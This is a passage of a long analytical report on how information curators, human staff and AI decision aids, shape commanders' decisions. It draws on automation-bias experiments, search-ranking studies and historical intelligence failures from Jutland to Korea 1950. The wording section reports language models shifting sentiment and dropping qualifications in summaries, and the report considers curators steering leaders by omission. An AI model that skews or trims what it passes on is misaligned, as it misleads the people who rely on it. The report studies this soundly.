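Like image analysts in a headquarters, radiologists search many images for a few important objects, increasingly with software that marks suspicious areas. In an early study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers without software detected 46 percent of a set of cancers on mammograms. Another group, whose software had failed to mark those cancers, detected 21 percent.

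Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the others, the researchers chose the results themselves, but the radiologists believed an AI program had produced them. Four of these results wrongly labelled a cancer "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7 percent of those cancers without AI, and between 20.7 and 33.0 percent when shown the wrong label.

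| | What the aid did | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: 80 students | Did not announce an event | 3% | 41% |
| Alberdi and colleagues: mammogram readers | Did not mark a cancer | 54% | 79% |
| Bernstein and colleagues: five radiologists | Labelled a cancer "normal" | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |

Bernstein and colleagues' analysis included only five radiologists and four such cancers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An explicit "normal" may also persuade people more than silence does. But the three experiments used different tasks and groups of people, and in all three, people overlooked things they would probably have found without the aid.

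In two of the AI sessions, the only planned difference was whether the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. When they believed it would stay, they wrongly ordered follow-up scans for 86.0 percent of the healthy patients whom the AI had labelled abnormal, compared with 80.5 percent when they believed it would not. They also missed more cancers when they believed the result would stay, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to disagree with an AI on the record. A headquarters that logs every recommendation and override to hold people accountable might have the same problem.

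A newer study found that AI can help people who have too much to look at. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) had two doctors review 249 videos from cameras that patients had swallowed. For each video, one doctor saw boxes that an AI had drawn around possible lesions and the other worked without them. The doctors missed 1.2 percent of the lesions with AI and 13.6 percent without it, and AI cut the average reading time from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes.

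The researchers had set a very low detection threshold, so the software drew almost 1,500 boxes per video, 63 percent of them around nothing of interest. This is the loose setting from the launcher example, and it worked well here because the doctors could dismiss false boxes quickly.

Yet the doctors using the AI recorded only lesions that it had flagged, although they were free to search the rest of the video. The 18 lesions they missed with AI were known only because the other doctor, working without it, had found them. Lesions that both doctors missed were not counted. If a headquarters stopped having people read some of its material without AI, it would lose this way of discovering what the software overlooks.

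Doctors also sometimes ignore AI when it is right. Studies of human–AI interaction in breast screening often use AI as one of two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had correctly flagged 13 of them, but the doctor dismissed the flag. In the other 32 cases, the first reader also missed the cancer.

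### The order of results

The order of a list can influence what people conclude, even when every item remains available. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who researched candidates on a mock search engine. The researchers placed pages that favoured one candidate at the top for some voters and at the bottom for others. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more, and they could disguise the bias so that voters showed no awareness of it.

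Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, as part of a series of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. After searching, the number of people who preferred the candidate favoured by the ranking rose by 39 percent, for example from 50 people in 100 to about 70. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22 percent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14 percent. Only alternating the pages for the two candidates eliminated the shift.

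Tim Draws and colleagues got a different result in 2021. They gave people with mild opinions on a debated topic a balanced set of search results and varied only the order. The order made no measurable difference to how much people changed their minds. People seemed instead to move towards the majority view among the pages they had read.

These findings are compatible if ranking affects people's conclusions mainly by determining what they read before they stop. A staff officer with five reports and plenty of time might then reach the same conclusion whatever order the reports are in. But when there are 2,075 alerts and the screen shows 50, the ranking determines which ones the officer reads.

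Unlike an undecided voter, an officer assessing a threat has training, has probably formed a view already and can ask for more information. But most reports about an unfamiliar enemy unit will be new to the officer, much as the candidates were to many of the voters.

The tone of the items at the top may matter too. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries of product reviews, cites earlier research in which negative reviews affected purchases more than positive ones did. If military staff react the same way, ten alarming reports at the top of a list would influence them more than ten reassuring ones.

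### Wording and omission in summaries

A language model can change the impression a text gives without adding anything false. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared models' summaries with the originals and found that the models changed the sentiment in roughly a quarter of cases. People were also more likely to want a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

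A patrol might report that it "saw no launchers but could search only half the valley before dark". A summary that reads "patrol found no launchers in the valley" contains no invented fact, but a commander who relies on it might send a convoy through. If the model tends to drop such qualifications, it will do so in hundreds of reports, and the picture will make the situation look safer than the original reports do.

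Readers could in principle catch these changes by checking the summary. Biro and colleagues planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

The effort of making a correction also affects whether people make it. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, a finding that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its review of automation bias. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. An interface that lets people accept a summary with one click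 but asks for a written reason to change it therefore probably leaves more errors uncorrected.

### Showing uncertainty on the map

A map could show a classifier's probabilities as well as a target's most likely identity. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two ways of doing this on a common operational picture. The researchers simulated a battle in which software identified targets, and displayed the battle on a tactical map that soldiers use. They paused the simulation at decision points to ask users what they understood about the situation.

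One version of the display printed the probabilities in a label next to each symbol. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the pointer over it to see the numbers. Users understood the situation better with the label, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small and the researchers compared only two designs, so the experiment cannot show how much better commanders' decisions would be with the label.

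The practical difference may be larger in a headquarters, where many people see the map on a wall or in a briefing slide and cannot move a pointer over anything. However, labeling each of 300 symbols with three probabilities would make the map unreadable, so someone would have to choose which uncertainties to show.

The West Point experiment suggests that trained people use information about reliability. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when they described it as still in testing. The civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

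This is sensible behaviour if the description is true. But in the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so "extensively tested" advice was no better than the rest. The cadets' habit therefore made it easier for anyone who could choose the description to influence them. Uncertainty labels on a map help a commander only if they are accurate and someone other than the curator has checked them.

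### From the laboratory to a headquarters

People seem to resist wrong advice better when they make their own judgement first. The cadets did this, and so did the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw an AI's estimate. The experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Bernstein's radiologists saw the AI's label together with the X-ray and made many more errors. The tasks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. It still implies that some staff should look at the evidence before they see the software's labels, which is difficult when the software has already selected that evidence.

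In the same experiment, the medical experts gave in to wrong advice no more often under time pressure, at a rate of about 7 percent, but their errors were larger. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Neither experiment reproduced the stress on the crew of the *Vincennes*.

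Experience partly protects people from a system's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. But in a study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. Seniority may therefore protect a commander from a bad recommendation but not help the commander notice what the system leaves out.

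None of these experiments tested senior commanders, who rarely have to identify aircraft from photographs and who receive most of their information after several officers have discussed it. Unlike students in a laboratory, commanders also have the authority to ask difficult questions. But they are further from the evidence than anyone in these studies, and a busy commander may have less chance to notice that something is missing.

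There is almost as little research on teams. Skitka's pairs of students sat at the same display, and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. A military staff has intelligence officers, operations officers and liaison officers from other units, some with their own sources. Such a team might do much better than two students, or each member might assume that somebody else had checked. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation could, through its standing procedures, instruct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individuals would not detect the resulting errors, because they would come from the organisation.

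Long use of a mostly reliable system is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Yet the laboratory aids failed often. Skitka's aid missed six events in 100, Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and the advice at West Point was wrong about half the time.

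Skitka's students met six silent failures in a little over an hour. If a military system missed one important event in 1,000, and events came at the same pace as in the experiment, an officer would need about 67 hours at the display to meet six failures. The officer would also see nearly 6,000 correct alerts in that time. Few laboratories could keep volunteers that long, but a watch officer could work that many hours in two weeks.

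## Historical cases in which people without command shaped the decision

Long before software did so, other people selected the reports that admirals, presidents and governments relied on. In four well-documented cases, officers with no right to make the decision controlled much of what the decision-maker knew. How much real authority this gave them depends on what the decision-maker would otherwise have done.

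### Jutland, 1916

The main British and German fleets fought their only battle of the First World War off Denmark on 31 May 1916. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, counts 151 British warships and 99 German ones. The British Grand Fleet, under Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, continued to dominate the North Sea. But it lost six major warships while Germany lost two, and the German fleet got home during the night.

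Much of what Jellicoe knew in advance came from Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section in London, which read German naval signals with the help of captured codebooks. Room 40 gave its decrypts to the Admiralty's operations staff rather than directly to Jellicoe, and Rear Admiral Henry Oliver, the chief of the war staff, was responsible for passing information to commanders at sea.

This arrangement worked well on 30 May. Room 40 saw that the Germans were preparing to sail, and Jellicoe's whole force was at sea that night, hours before the Germans left port. Naval Gazing's *Codebreaking and Jutland* (2022) describes how the trouble began around noon the next day, when Captain Thomas Jackson, the director of operations, came to Room 40 and asked where direction-finding stations placed the call sign DK. The staff told him it was in Wilhelmshaven, the German base.

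The answer was correct, but Room 40 knew that the German commander, Admiral Reinhard Scheer, used DK only in harbour and transferred it to a shore station when he sailed. Jackson did not ask where Scheer was, and nobody explained the difference to him. Oliver then told Jellicoe that direction finding placed the German flagship in port at 11.10 that morning.

Jellicoe continued at an economical speed. About three hours later, British battlecruisers under Vice Admiral Sir David Beatty sighted German battlecruisers, and Jellicoe soon learned that Scheer was close behind them. The error left him less daylight in which to fight and made him doubt what London sent him afterwards.

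By nightfall Jellicoe had placed his fleet between Scheer and the German ports, and he hoped to resume the battle at dawn. Scheer could go home by a southern route along the Frisian coast, by Horns Reef off Denmark to the south-east, or by the long way round Denmark. Jellicoe thought the southern route most likely, but Scheer chose Horns Reef.

Late that evening, the Admiralty sent Jellicoe a position for the rear of the German fleet, taken from a German signal. Room 40 had read the signal correctly, but the German ship that sent it had misjudged its position by about ten miles. Jellicoe could see that the report was wrong because his flagship had been at that spot at the time stated.

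The Admiralty's next important message, at 10.41 pm, gave Scheer's true course and speed. The course led to Horns Reef when plotted on a chart, but the message did not name the place. Jellicoe saw the message roughly one to two hours later and disregarded it.

Jutland 1916's *Decryption and Intelligence* lists intelligence that the Admiralty did not send to Jellicoe. By 10.10 pm, Room 40 had decrypted Scheer's urgent request for airships to scout Horns Reef at dawn, which showed where he was going. The operations staff did not pass it on. An hour later, Room 40 decrypted an order for German destroyers to assemble at Horns Reef at 4 am "with our main fleet", but it dropped those four words from the version it gave to the operations staff. The historian Patrick Beesly counted 16 useful decrypts that reached the operations staff that night, and the staff sent three of them to Jellicoe.

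Historians offer different reasons. Naval Gazing suggests that Oliver was probably napping and had left Jackson in charge. Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland*, which draws on work by the historian Jason Hines, emphasizes secrecy more. The Admiralty feared that the Germans would discover their codes were broken, so it disguised decrypts as direction-finding reports, and the staff saw no way to disguise a request for airships. Jellicoe had long considered direction finding unreliable, and the disguise hid the best reason for believing the message, which was that it came from a decrypt.

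Jellicoe later wrote that the full set of decrypts would have left him with "little or no doubt" about Scheer's route. He had an interest in saying so, since critics attacked his conduct of the battle for years. Wavell Room agrees that Jellicoe would have turned towards Horns Reef and estimates that the Germans would have lost at least two or three battlecruisers and all six of their old battleships.

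Some evidence suggests the Admiralty deserves less of the blame. Jellicoe received the Germans' correct course and had signs of fighting behind him as they broke through the rear of his formation, but he continued south. His captains and admirals also told him little. Jutland 1916's *British Battlefield Intelligence* notes that he learned of the loss of two of his battlecruisers only the next morning, when he asked Beatty directly.

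Even so, the airship request would probably have changed Jellicoe's mind, because it named the place, did not depend on anyone's navigation, and would have confirmed the course he had just dismissed. The Admiralty staff wanted to stop Scheer from escaping as much as Jellicoe did, yet they still had a large influence on his decision. The economic models of biased advisers do not cover this kind of influence.

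### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam and obtained a resolution from Congress that gave him wide powers to fight in Southeast Asia.

Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* concludes that the second attack never happened. Hanyok worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and he found 122 relevant intelligence reports and translations in its archives. The agency had used 15 to support the official account. The 122 documents showed that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night of the supposed attack salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

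At the start of the night, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted part of a message ordering boats to prepare for "military operations", and reported at the highest priority that an attack on the destroyers might be coming. The intercepted text did not name a target, and the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" could also mean a voyage. A Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling. It considered this routine, so it gave its report a much lower priority, and the report went out two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

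Phu Bai corrected its warning sooner. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, it reported that two torpedo boats, one of which the warning had named, were to be towed to port. But by then the crews were expecting an attack. They fired at radar contacts that appeared and vanished, and their sonar operators mistook the noise of the ships' own sharp turns for torpedoes. Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, reported within an hour that the action left "many doubts".

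An NSA translation then seemed to confirm that a battle had just taken place. In it, a North Vietnamese naval authority said that "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". Almost three hours earlier, translators at San Miguel had translated the passage as the loss of two *comrades*, which probably referred to casualties from 2 August. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. And its translation did not show that the sender had prepared the message within about an hour of the first shots, too early to report on the whole engagement.

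According to Hanyok, the agency's later summaries and its October chronology left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant signals intelligence. The chronology used six of 59 reports on the supposed attack, and all six could suggest hostile intent. One summary quoted an intercept as "Khoai had met the enemy", but San Miguel had translated it as "when you meet the enemy", an instruction about a possible future clash.

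Hanyok thought the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's account, but he did not find a conspiracy at all levels. He described a small team of tired analysts, some barely out of language school, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours. They were unsure which day's fighting the crucial message described. In what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", they matched it to the supposed battle because it was intercepted at about that time. Officials in Washington received the conclusion without the analysts' doubts, an example of uncertainty absorption.

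#### Would Johnson have acted anyway?

Johnson had approved the strikes by 2 pm in Washington, and the NSA did not issue its translation until 2.33 pm, so the translation cannot have caused his initial approval. The warning from Phu Bai may have contributed to it. He had other reasons to act. He was running for election against Barry Goldwater, who favoured a tougher policy, and his administration had drafted a resolution for Congress in June.

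The strikes had been approved but not yet carried out. *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) cites a Defense Department study of what happened next. At around 4 pm, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the US commander in the Pacific, discussed the possibility that there had been no attack. McNamara did not want to launch the strikes until he had a definite report. About an hour and a half later, Sharp told him he was now satisfied that there had been an attack, because the North Vietnamese had said they had sacrificed two ships. McNamara let the strikes go ahead. In a recorded call, Sharp said the translation "pins it down better than anything so far".

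In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputed Hanyok's account. He accepted that there had been no second attack but denied that the agency had misled anyone. He argued that it had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other recipients, and that Johnson knew about the disagreement over "boats" and "comrades". He also argued that the strikes rested mainly on eyewitness accounts, citing McNamara's statement to senators in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

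Hanyok showed from the transcript that those words were Senator Stuart Symington's. But McNamara agreed with them, and had just said he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. He was defending his own record, so his statement is weak evidence either way. An older NSA history says that Johnson's approach to Congress rested mainly on signals intelligence.

Giles has a stronger point about timing. Most of the omissions Hanyok documents are in summaries and a chronology that the NSA produced after McNamara had released the strikes, so they cannot explain that decision. The omissions may have affected what officials told Congress that week, and they certainly affected later inquiries, because the agency gave Senate investigators material from the chronology in 1968 and 1975.

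A roughly comparable incident followed six weeks later, on 18 September, when two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike but ordered a search for wreckage. The search found nothing, the available intercepts showed the North Vietnamese trying to avoid a fight, and Johnson did not retaliate.

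Johnson already had his resolution by September and may have been more sceptical after August, so the two incidents differ in more than the intelligence. But the September case suggests that confused reports from ships at night were not enough by themselves to prompt a strike. Most likely, Johnson was ready to strike in August, but accurate intelligence on 4 August would at least have delayed him, and a day's delay would have exposed the mistake.

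### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and found its front lines thinly manned. Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to mobilise. The government and the high command had the authority to call them up. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, lacked that authority, but he had unusual control over whether those leaders would think a call-up necessary.

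His department was Israel's only source of intelligence analysis at the time, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). It firmly assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could destroy the Israeli air force, and Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. The analysts judged that Egypt had not yet met these conditions, so they interpreted its build-up along the Suez Canal as something other than preparation for war.

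An assumption like this works as a filter even if analysts pass on every report. According to minutes described by Israel National News, Zeira told a General Staff meeting before the war about the Arab build-up on both borders and admitted that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria. He is also remembered for calling the probability of war "low, even lower than low". His listeners heard the facts together with an expert's assurance that they did not mean war was coming.

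#### The special means of collection

The most serious accusation concerns secret listening devices in Egypt, which Israelis called the "special means of collection". The few leaders who knew about them considered them an "insurance policy", according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. They expected the devices to warn Israel in time to mobilise.

The devices were off in the week before the war. Colonel Menachem Digli, who ran intelligence collection, testified that he had asked Zeira several times a day to switch them on and that Zeira refused (*New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, The Times of Israel). Zeira feared that using them too early would expose them.

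The chief of staff, David Elazar, was uneasy about the build-up and asked Zeira four or five days before the war whether the devices were on. The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whose account appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, argues that Zeira deliberately led Elazar to believe they were. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, got a similar answer later that week. Zeira had the devices switched on only on the eve of the war, too late to help.

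If this is right, Elazar and Dayan drew the wrong conclusion from the devices' silence. As an invented example, suppose a leader puts the chance of war at 30 percent and expects the devices, when on, to detect preparations 80 percent of the time and give no false warnings. If the devices are on and detect nothing, the leader should lower the estimate to about 8 percent. If they are off, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. A leader who wrongly believes the devices are on can therefore feel safer than the evidence justifies, even if no one has fabricated a report about the enemy.

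Historians disagree about what Zeira intended. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, sharply criticised him for not knowing that some of the special means were not working, according to Ynet's *Eli Zeira, IDF intelligence chief widely blamed for Yom Kippur War failure*. The commission thus accused him of negligence rather than deceit, which is hard to reconcile with Digli's testimony that Zeira kept refusing to turn them on. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* examines whether Zeira misled his superiors and whether the special means could have given a warning. Its full title suggests that Dayan shared responsibility for keeping them off.

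It is also uncertain what the leaders would have done if they had known that the device was not operating. Elazar was already worried, and he accepted that war was imminent when the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent a warning early on 6 October. He would probably have pressed for mobilisation sooner if he had known. Dayan still thought war unlikely after the Mossad's warning, according to Moreshet, so he might not have changed his mind if he had known about the device.

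The Mossad's warning came only hours before the attack, but it shows the value of a source that Zeira's analysts did not control. The commission's conclusions led to the dismissal of Zeira and Elazar, and Israel later set up a devil's-advocate unit within military intelligence.

### Germany, 1944

By the spring of 1944, the German army in France expected an Allied invasion but did not know where the Allies would land. Colonel Alexis von Roenne led Fremde Heere West ("Foreign Armies West"), the army intelligence department that estimated the strength of the British and American forces. He commanded none of the divisions waiting in France, but his estimates helped determine how many enemy divisions appeared on Hitler's maps.

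The Allies were trying to deceive the same readers. Their plan, Operation Fortitude, was meant to make the Germans expect the main landing at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and treat Normandy as a diversion. They created a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler* says they assigned it some real divisions that were training for Normandy and invented dozens of other units. Signallers sent the radio traffic that such a force would produce, and workers set out hundreds of inflatable tanks.

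The story worked only if Britain appeared to contain enough troops for two invasions. According to the University of Sydney's *Double Cross 1944*, the Allies needed to suggest that they had at least 80 divisions. The historian Ben Macintyre writes that von Roenne's department inflated the count from 44 real divisions to 89. The 45 extra divisions roughly matched the entire real force, so a German commander who believed the estimate could see a major landing in Normandy and still expect another of similar size.

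#### Was the inflation deliberate?

Historians disagree about whether von Roenne inflated the numbers on purpose and about his motive. Macintyre argues that he was sabotaging the German war effort from inside, passing on every Allied ruse and accepting invented units regardless of the evidence. In 1943 von Roenne had also vouched for forged documents that pointed to landings in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. He was a conservative Christian who detested Hitler, and the regime executed him in October 1944.

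Others think the Allies simply fooled von Roenne. CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, an assessment of a book on Allied deception, treats him as an example of deception and self-deception. It adds that British sources thought the book greatly exaggerated the role of German conspirators against Hitler in Allied deception. Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* describes him as both a victim of the deception and a committed opponent of Nazism. It also mentions that he discounted an invasion of Norway, another Allied invention. A saboteur who wanted to tie down as many German troops as possible might have been expected to endorse that threat too, although avoiding another false warning would also have helped him keep his credibility.

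A third explanation is that the inflation was deliberate but not disloyal. Warfare History Network dates the change to early 1944 and links it to Lieutenant Colonel Roger Michel, the new head of von Roenne's English section. In a much-repeated version, the two men believed that a rival Nazi intelligence service was halving their figures before Hitler saw them, so they doubled the figures to compensate. The rival service then stopped halving them. The story is hard to verify, but it describes a familiar problem. An adviser who expects a reader to discount his reports has a reason to exaggerate, and the exaggeration becomes dangerous when the reader starts to take him literally.

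Hitler could not have told from an estimate of 89 divisions alone which of these explanations was correct, because a credulous analyst, a saboteur and a loyal officer correcting for someone else's scepticism could all have produced the same number.

#### How much the estimate mattered

After the landings on 6 June, Hitler kept forces near Calais for nearly seven weeks, according to WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing*. It also notes that Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defending army group, stopped believing in a second landing. According to HistoryNet, the Allies estimated that if the Germans had recognised Normandy as the main assault and moved at once, they could have concentrated 31 divisions there within a month, nine of them armoured. The Allies could not have matched this by sea.

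This does not prove that von Roenne kept those divisions away, because Calais was an obvious place to land and Fortitude reached the Germans through double agents and false radio traffic as well as through his department. The deception also did not fully convince them. Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* quotes a German intelligence brief of 5 June that still named the whole coast from the Scheldt estuary in the Netherlands to Normandy as the most probable place of attack.

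An honest estimate of 44 divisions would have made a second landing much less plausible once most of the known divisions had appeared in Normandy. It might have shortened Hitler's delay by supporting Rommel's view. But Hitler often overruled his generals, and no one can say how many days it would have saved. Von Roenne's figures were the furthest from the truth of the four, but his influence is the least certain.

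### What the cases have in common

In three of the cases, the faulty picture encouraged leaders to change nothing, which they were already inclined to do. Jellicoe kept sailing south, Israel's leaders did not call up the reserves in time, and Hitler left his divisions where they were. As in the convoy model, a curator who wants no change can sometimes get it just by leaving out information. The influence is then hard to measure, since the leader might have done the same with perfect information.

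Johnson's decision to launch strikes needed more support from intelligence than a failure to act would have. McNamara wanted a positive report that an attack had taken place, and an absence of reports would not have persuaded him. He got that report because of a faulty translation.

Little of this was done out of malice. The Admiralty withheld decrypts and Zeira left his devices off, in both cases largely to protect a secret source. The NSA's staff apparently wanted to support the Navy. Only von Roenne may have been working against his own leader, and that is disputed. A search for traitors would probably have found none in the first three headquarters, so it would not have corrected the leaders' picture.

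Someone on the leader's own side usually had better information. Room 40 had the airship request, San Miguel had the right translation, and Digli knew the devices were off. In each case the information passed through someone who could delay it, shorten it or give it a low priority. The leaders at Jutland and in Washington might have caught the errors if they had asked to see the original reports. Elazar did ask a direct question, but if Bar-Joseph is right, the only person he thought to ask gave him a false answer.

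### Why failures are a poor sample

Historians choose cases like these because they ended badly. Staff officers leave things out of reports every day, usually without consequences, and no commission investigates those omissions. Suppose staffs make 10,000 significant omissions, 100 of them change a leader's decision, and ten of those lead to disasters large enough to prompt an inquiry. A historian who studies only those ten will find that the omission changed the decision every time, even though omissions did so in only 1 percent of all cases.

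The same sample also leaves out cases of influence. In the other 90 cases an omission changed the decision, but the result was acceptable or nobody connected it to the missing report. An officer who steered a commander towards a sensible choice would appear in the records, if at all, as a helpful member of staff. The historical record therefore probably exaggerates how often a given omission matters and misses most of the occasions on which one did, so it cannot be used to estimate either reliably.

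We know about even the failures only because someone kept the discarded material and later released it. Most of the reports were still in the NSA's archives, so Hanyok could count the ones it had left out, but he could not find the original Vietnamese text of the most important message. His study appeared in a classified journal in 2001, and the public did not see it until 2005. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, cites a New York Times report that senior NSA officials had feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq. The testimony about Israel's listening devices became public only after about 40 years.

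Naval Gazing credits Oliver with doing a magnificent job of passing on Room 40's intelligence, despite having far too much to do. He must have left out many decrypts on other nights, and some of those omissions may have been mistakes. When the German fleet stayed in port, mistaken and sound omissions had the same result, so nobody had a reason to record which were which, and little evidence survives.

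## Historical cases in which leaders ignored or dictated the intelligence

Some leaders had good intelligence and did not act on it, while others made their wishes so plain that their staffs supplied intelligence to match. Both kinds of case are evidence that controlling the operational picture is not the same as controlling the decision, although the staff's work still had some effect in most of them.

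### The Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million of its own soldiers and half a million from its allies. By one count, Joseph Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings of the attack, as Steury notes in *What Stalin Knew* (2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy. German aircraft had also flown hundreds of reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory, and Stalin had ordered his forces not to shoot them down.

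Stalin believed that Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, insisted on telling him the truth, and Stalin fired him in July 1940. The regime shot Proskurov the following year. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that conflicted with Stalin's belief, and his career prospered. According to HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book, Golikov dismissed invasion warnings as British or German disinformation.

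Golikov's report of 20 March 1941, which appears in a document list from Russia's Presidential Library, gave Stalin scenarios for German operations against the USSR. One was close to the real plan, with three army groups advancing towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But Golikov concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation, which gave Stalin a reason to disbelieve the warning.

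Golikov admitted in 1965, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him", as Bar-Joseph (2018) recounts in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*.

Golikov's labels may have made little difference, because Stalin also received warnings from the secret police, whose foreign agents reported on the German plans up to the attack. Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them.

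The historian Geoffrey Roberts doubts that Stalin dictated the intelligence. In *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018), he argues that Stalin received plenty of reports that contradicted him and sometimes reacted angrily, but did not stop them or insist that they match his opinion. Roberts puts more weight on complacency. Stalin and his generals expected the Red Army to hold the Germans at the border and then counter-attack, so he thought being wrong about the date would not be disastrous. Bar-Joseph replies that Stalin's most senior soldiers, Georgy Zhukov and Semyon Timoshenko, also wanted to delay the war but could see that an attack was coming.

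The evidence was also less clear at the time than it is now. By 21 June, 14 attack dates given in intelligence reports had passed without an attack, the historian Stephen Kotkin writes in an article that Anixneuseis reposted as *When Stalin Faced Hitler*. The Germans had spread a story that their build-up was meant to extort concessions, so even Stalin's best sources reported that both war and blackmail were coming. British intelligence interpreted the build-up similarly until the end of May, Gabriel Gorodetsky writes in a review in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019).

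Stalin was right that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, but he also treated warnings of a German attack from unconnected sources as parts of one British plot. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent and thinks each warning is only 1.05 times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. Eighty-seven independent warnings should raise the estimate to about 79 percent. If the leader thinks a single plot produced them all, they count as one warning and the estimate stays near 5 percent.

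The division counts in the intelligence may have mattered more than the labels. Soviet military intelligence estimated that 120 to 122 of Germany's 285 divisions faced the Soviet Union and that about as many faced Britain. Kotkin puts the true number facing the Soviet Union at around 200. Stalin could reject Golikov's opinion about a warning, but he had no easy way to correct a count that was about 80 divisions too low. Kotkin does not say whether anyone lowered the count on purpose.

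Stalin's confidence also affected the people who were supposed to inform him. When he insisted that Hitler would not attack, Zhukov and Timoshenko presumed that he had better information than they did. Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the central part of the border, answered a phone call about German actions by saying "Those at the top know better than us", although those at the top were relying on reports from commanders like him. On the last evening before the invasion, he was at the theatre when he received a new report that the Germans had removed the barbed wire on their side, and he stayed at the show.

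### Korea, 1950

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. MacArthur told President Harry Truman on 15 October that China was very unlikely to enter the war.

The Diplomat's *Is This the Worst Intelligence Chief in the US Army's History?* (2019) attributes to MacArthur the saying "You control intelligence, you control decision-making." He applied it to his own headquarters. According to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, he refused to let the CIA help prepare estimates for Korea or keep a representative in Tokyo, where he was based, and he had shut out the agency's predecessor during the Second World War. That left Major General Charles Willoughby, who had served on his staff since the late 1930s and worshipped him, as the only intelligence source he trusted.

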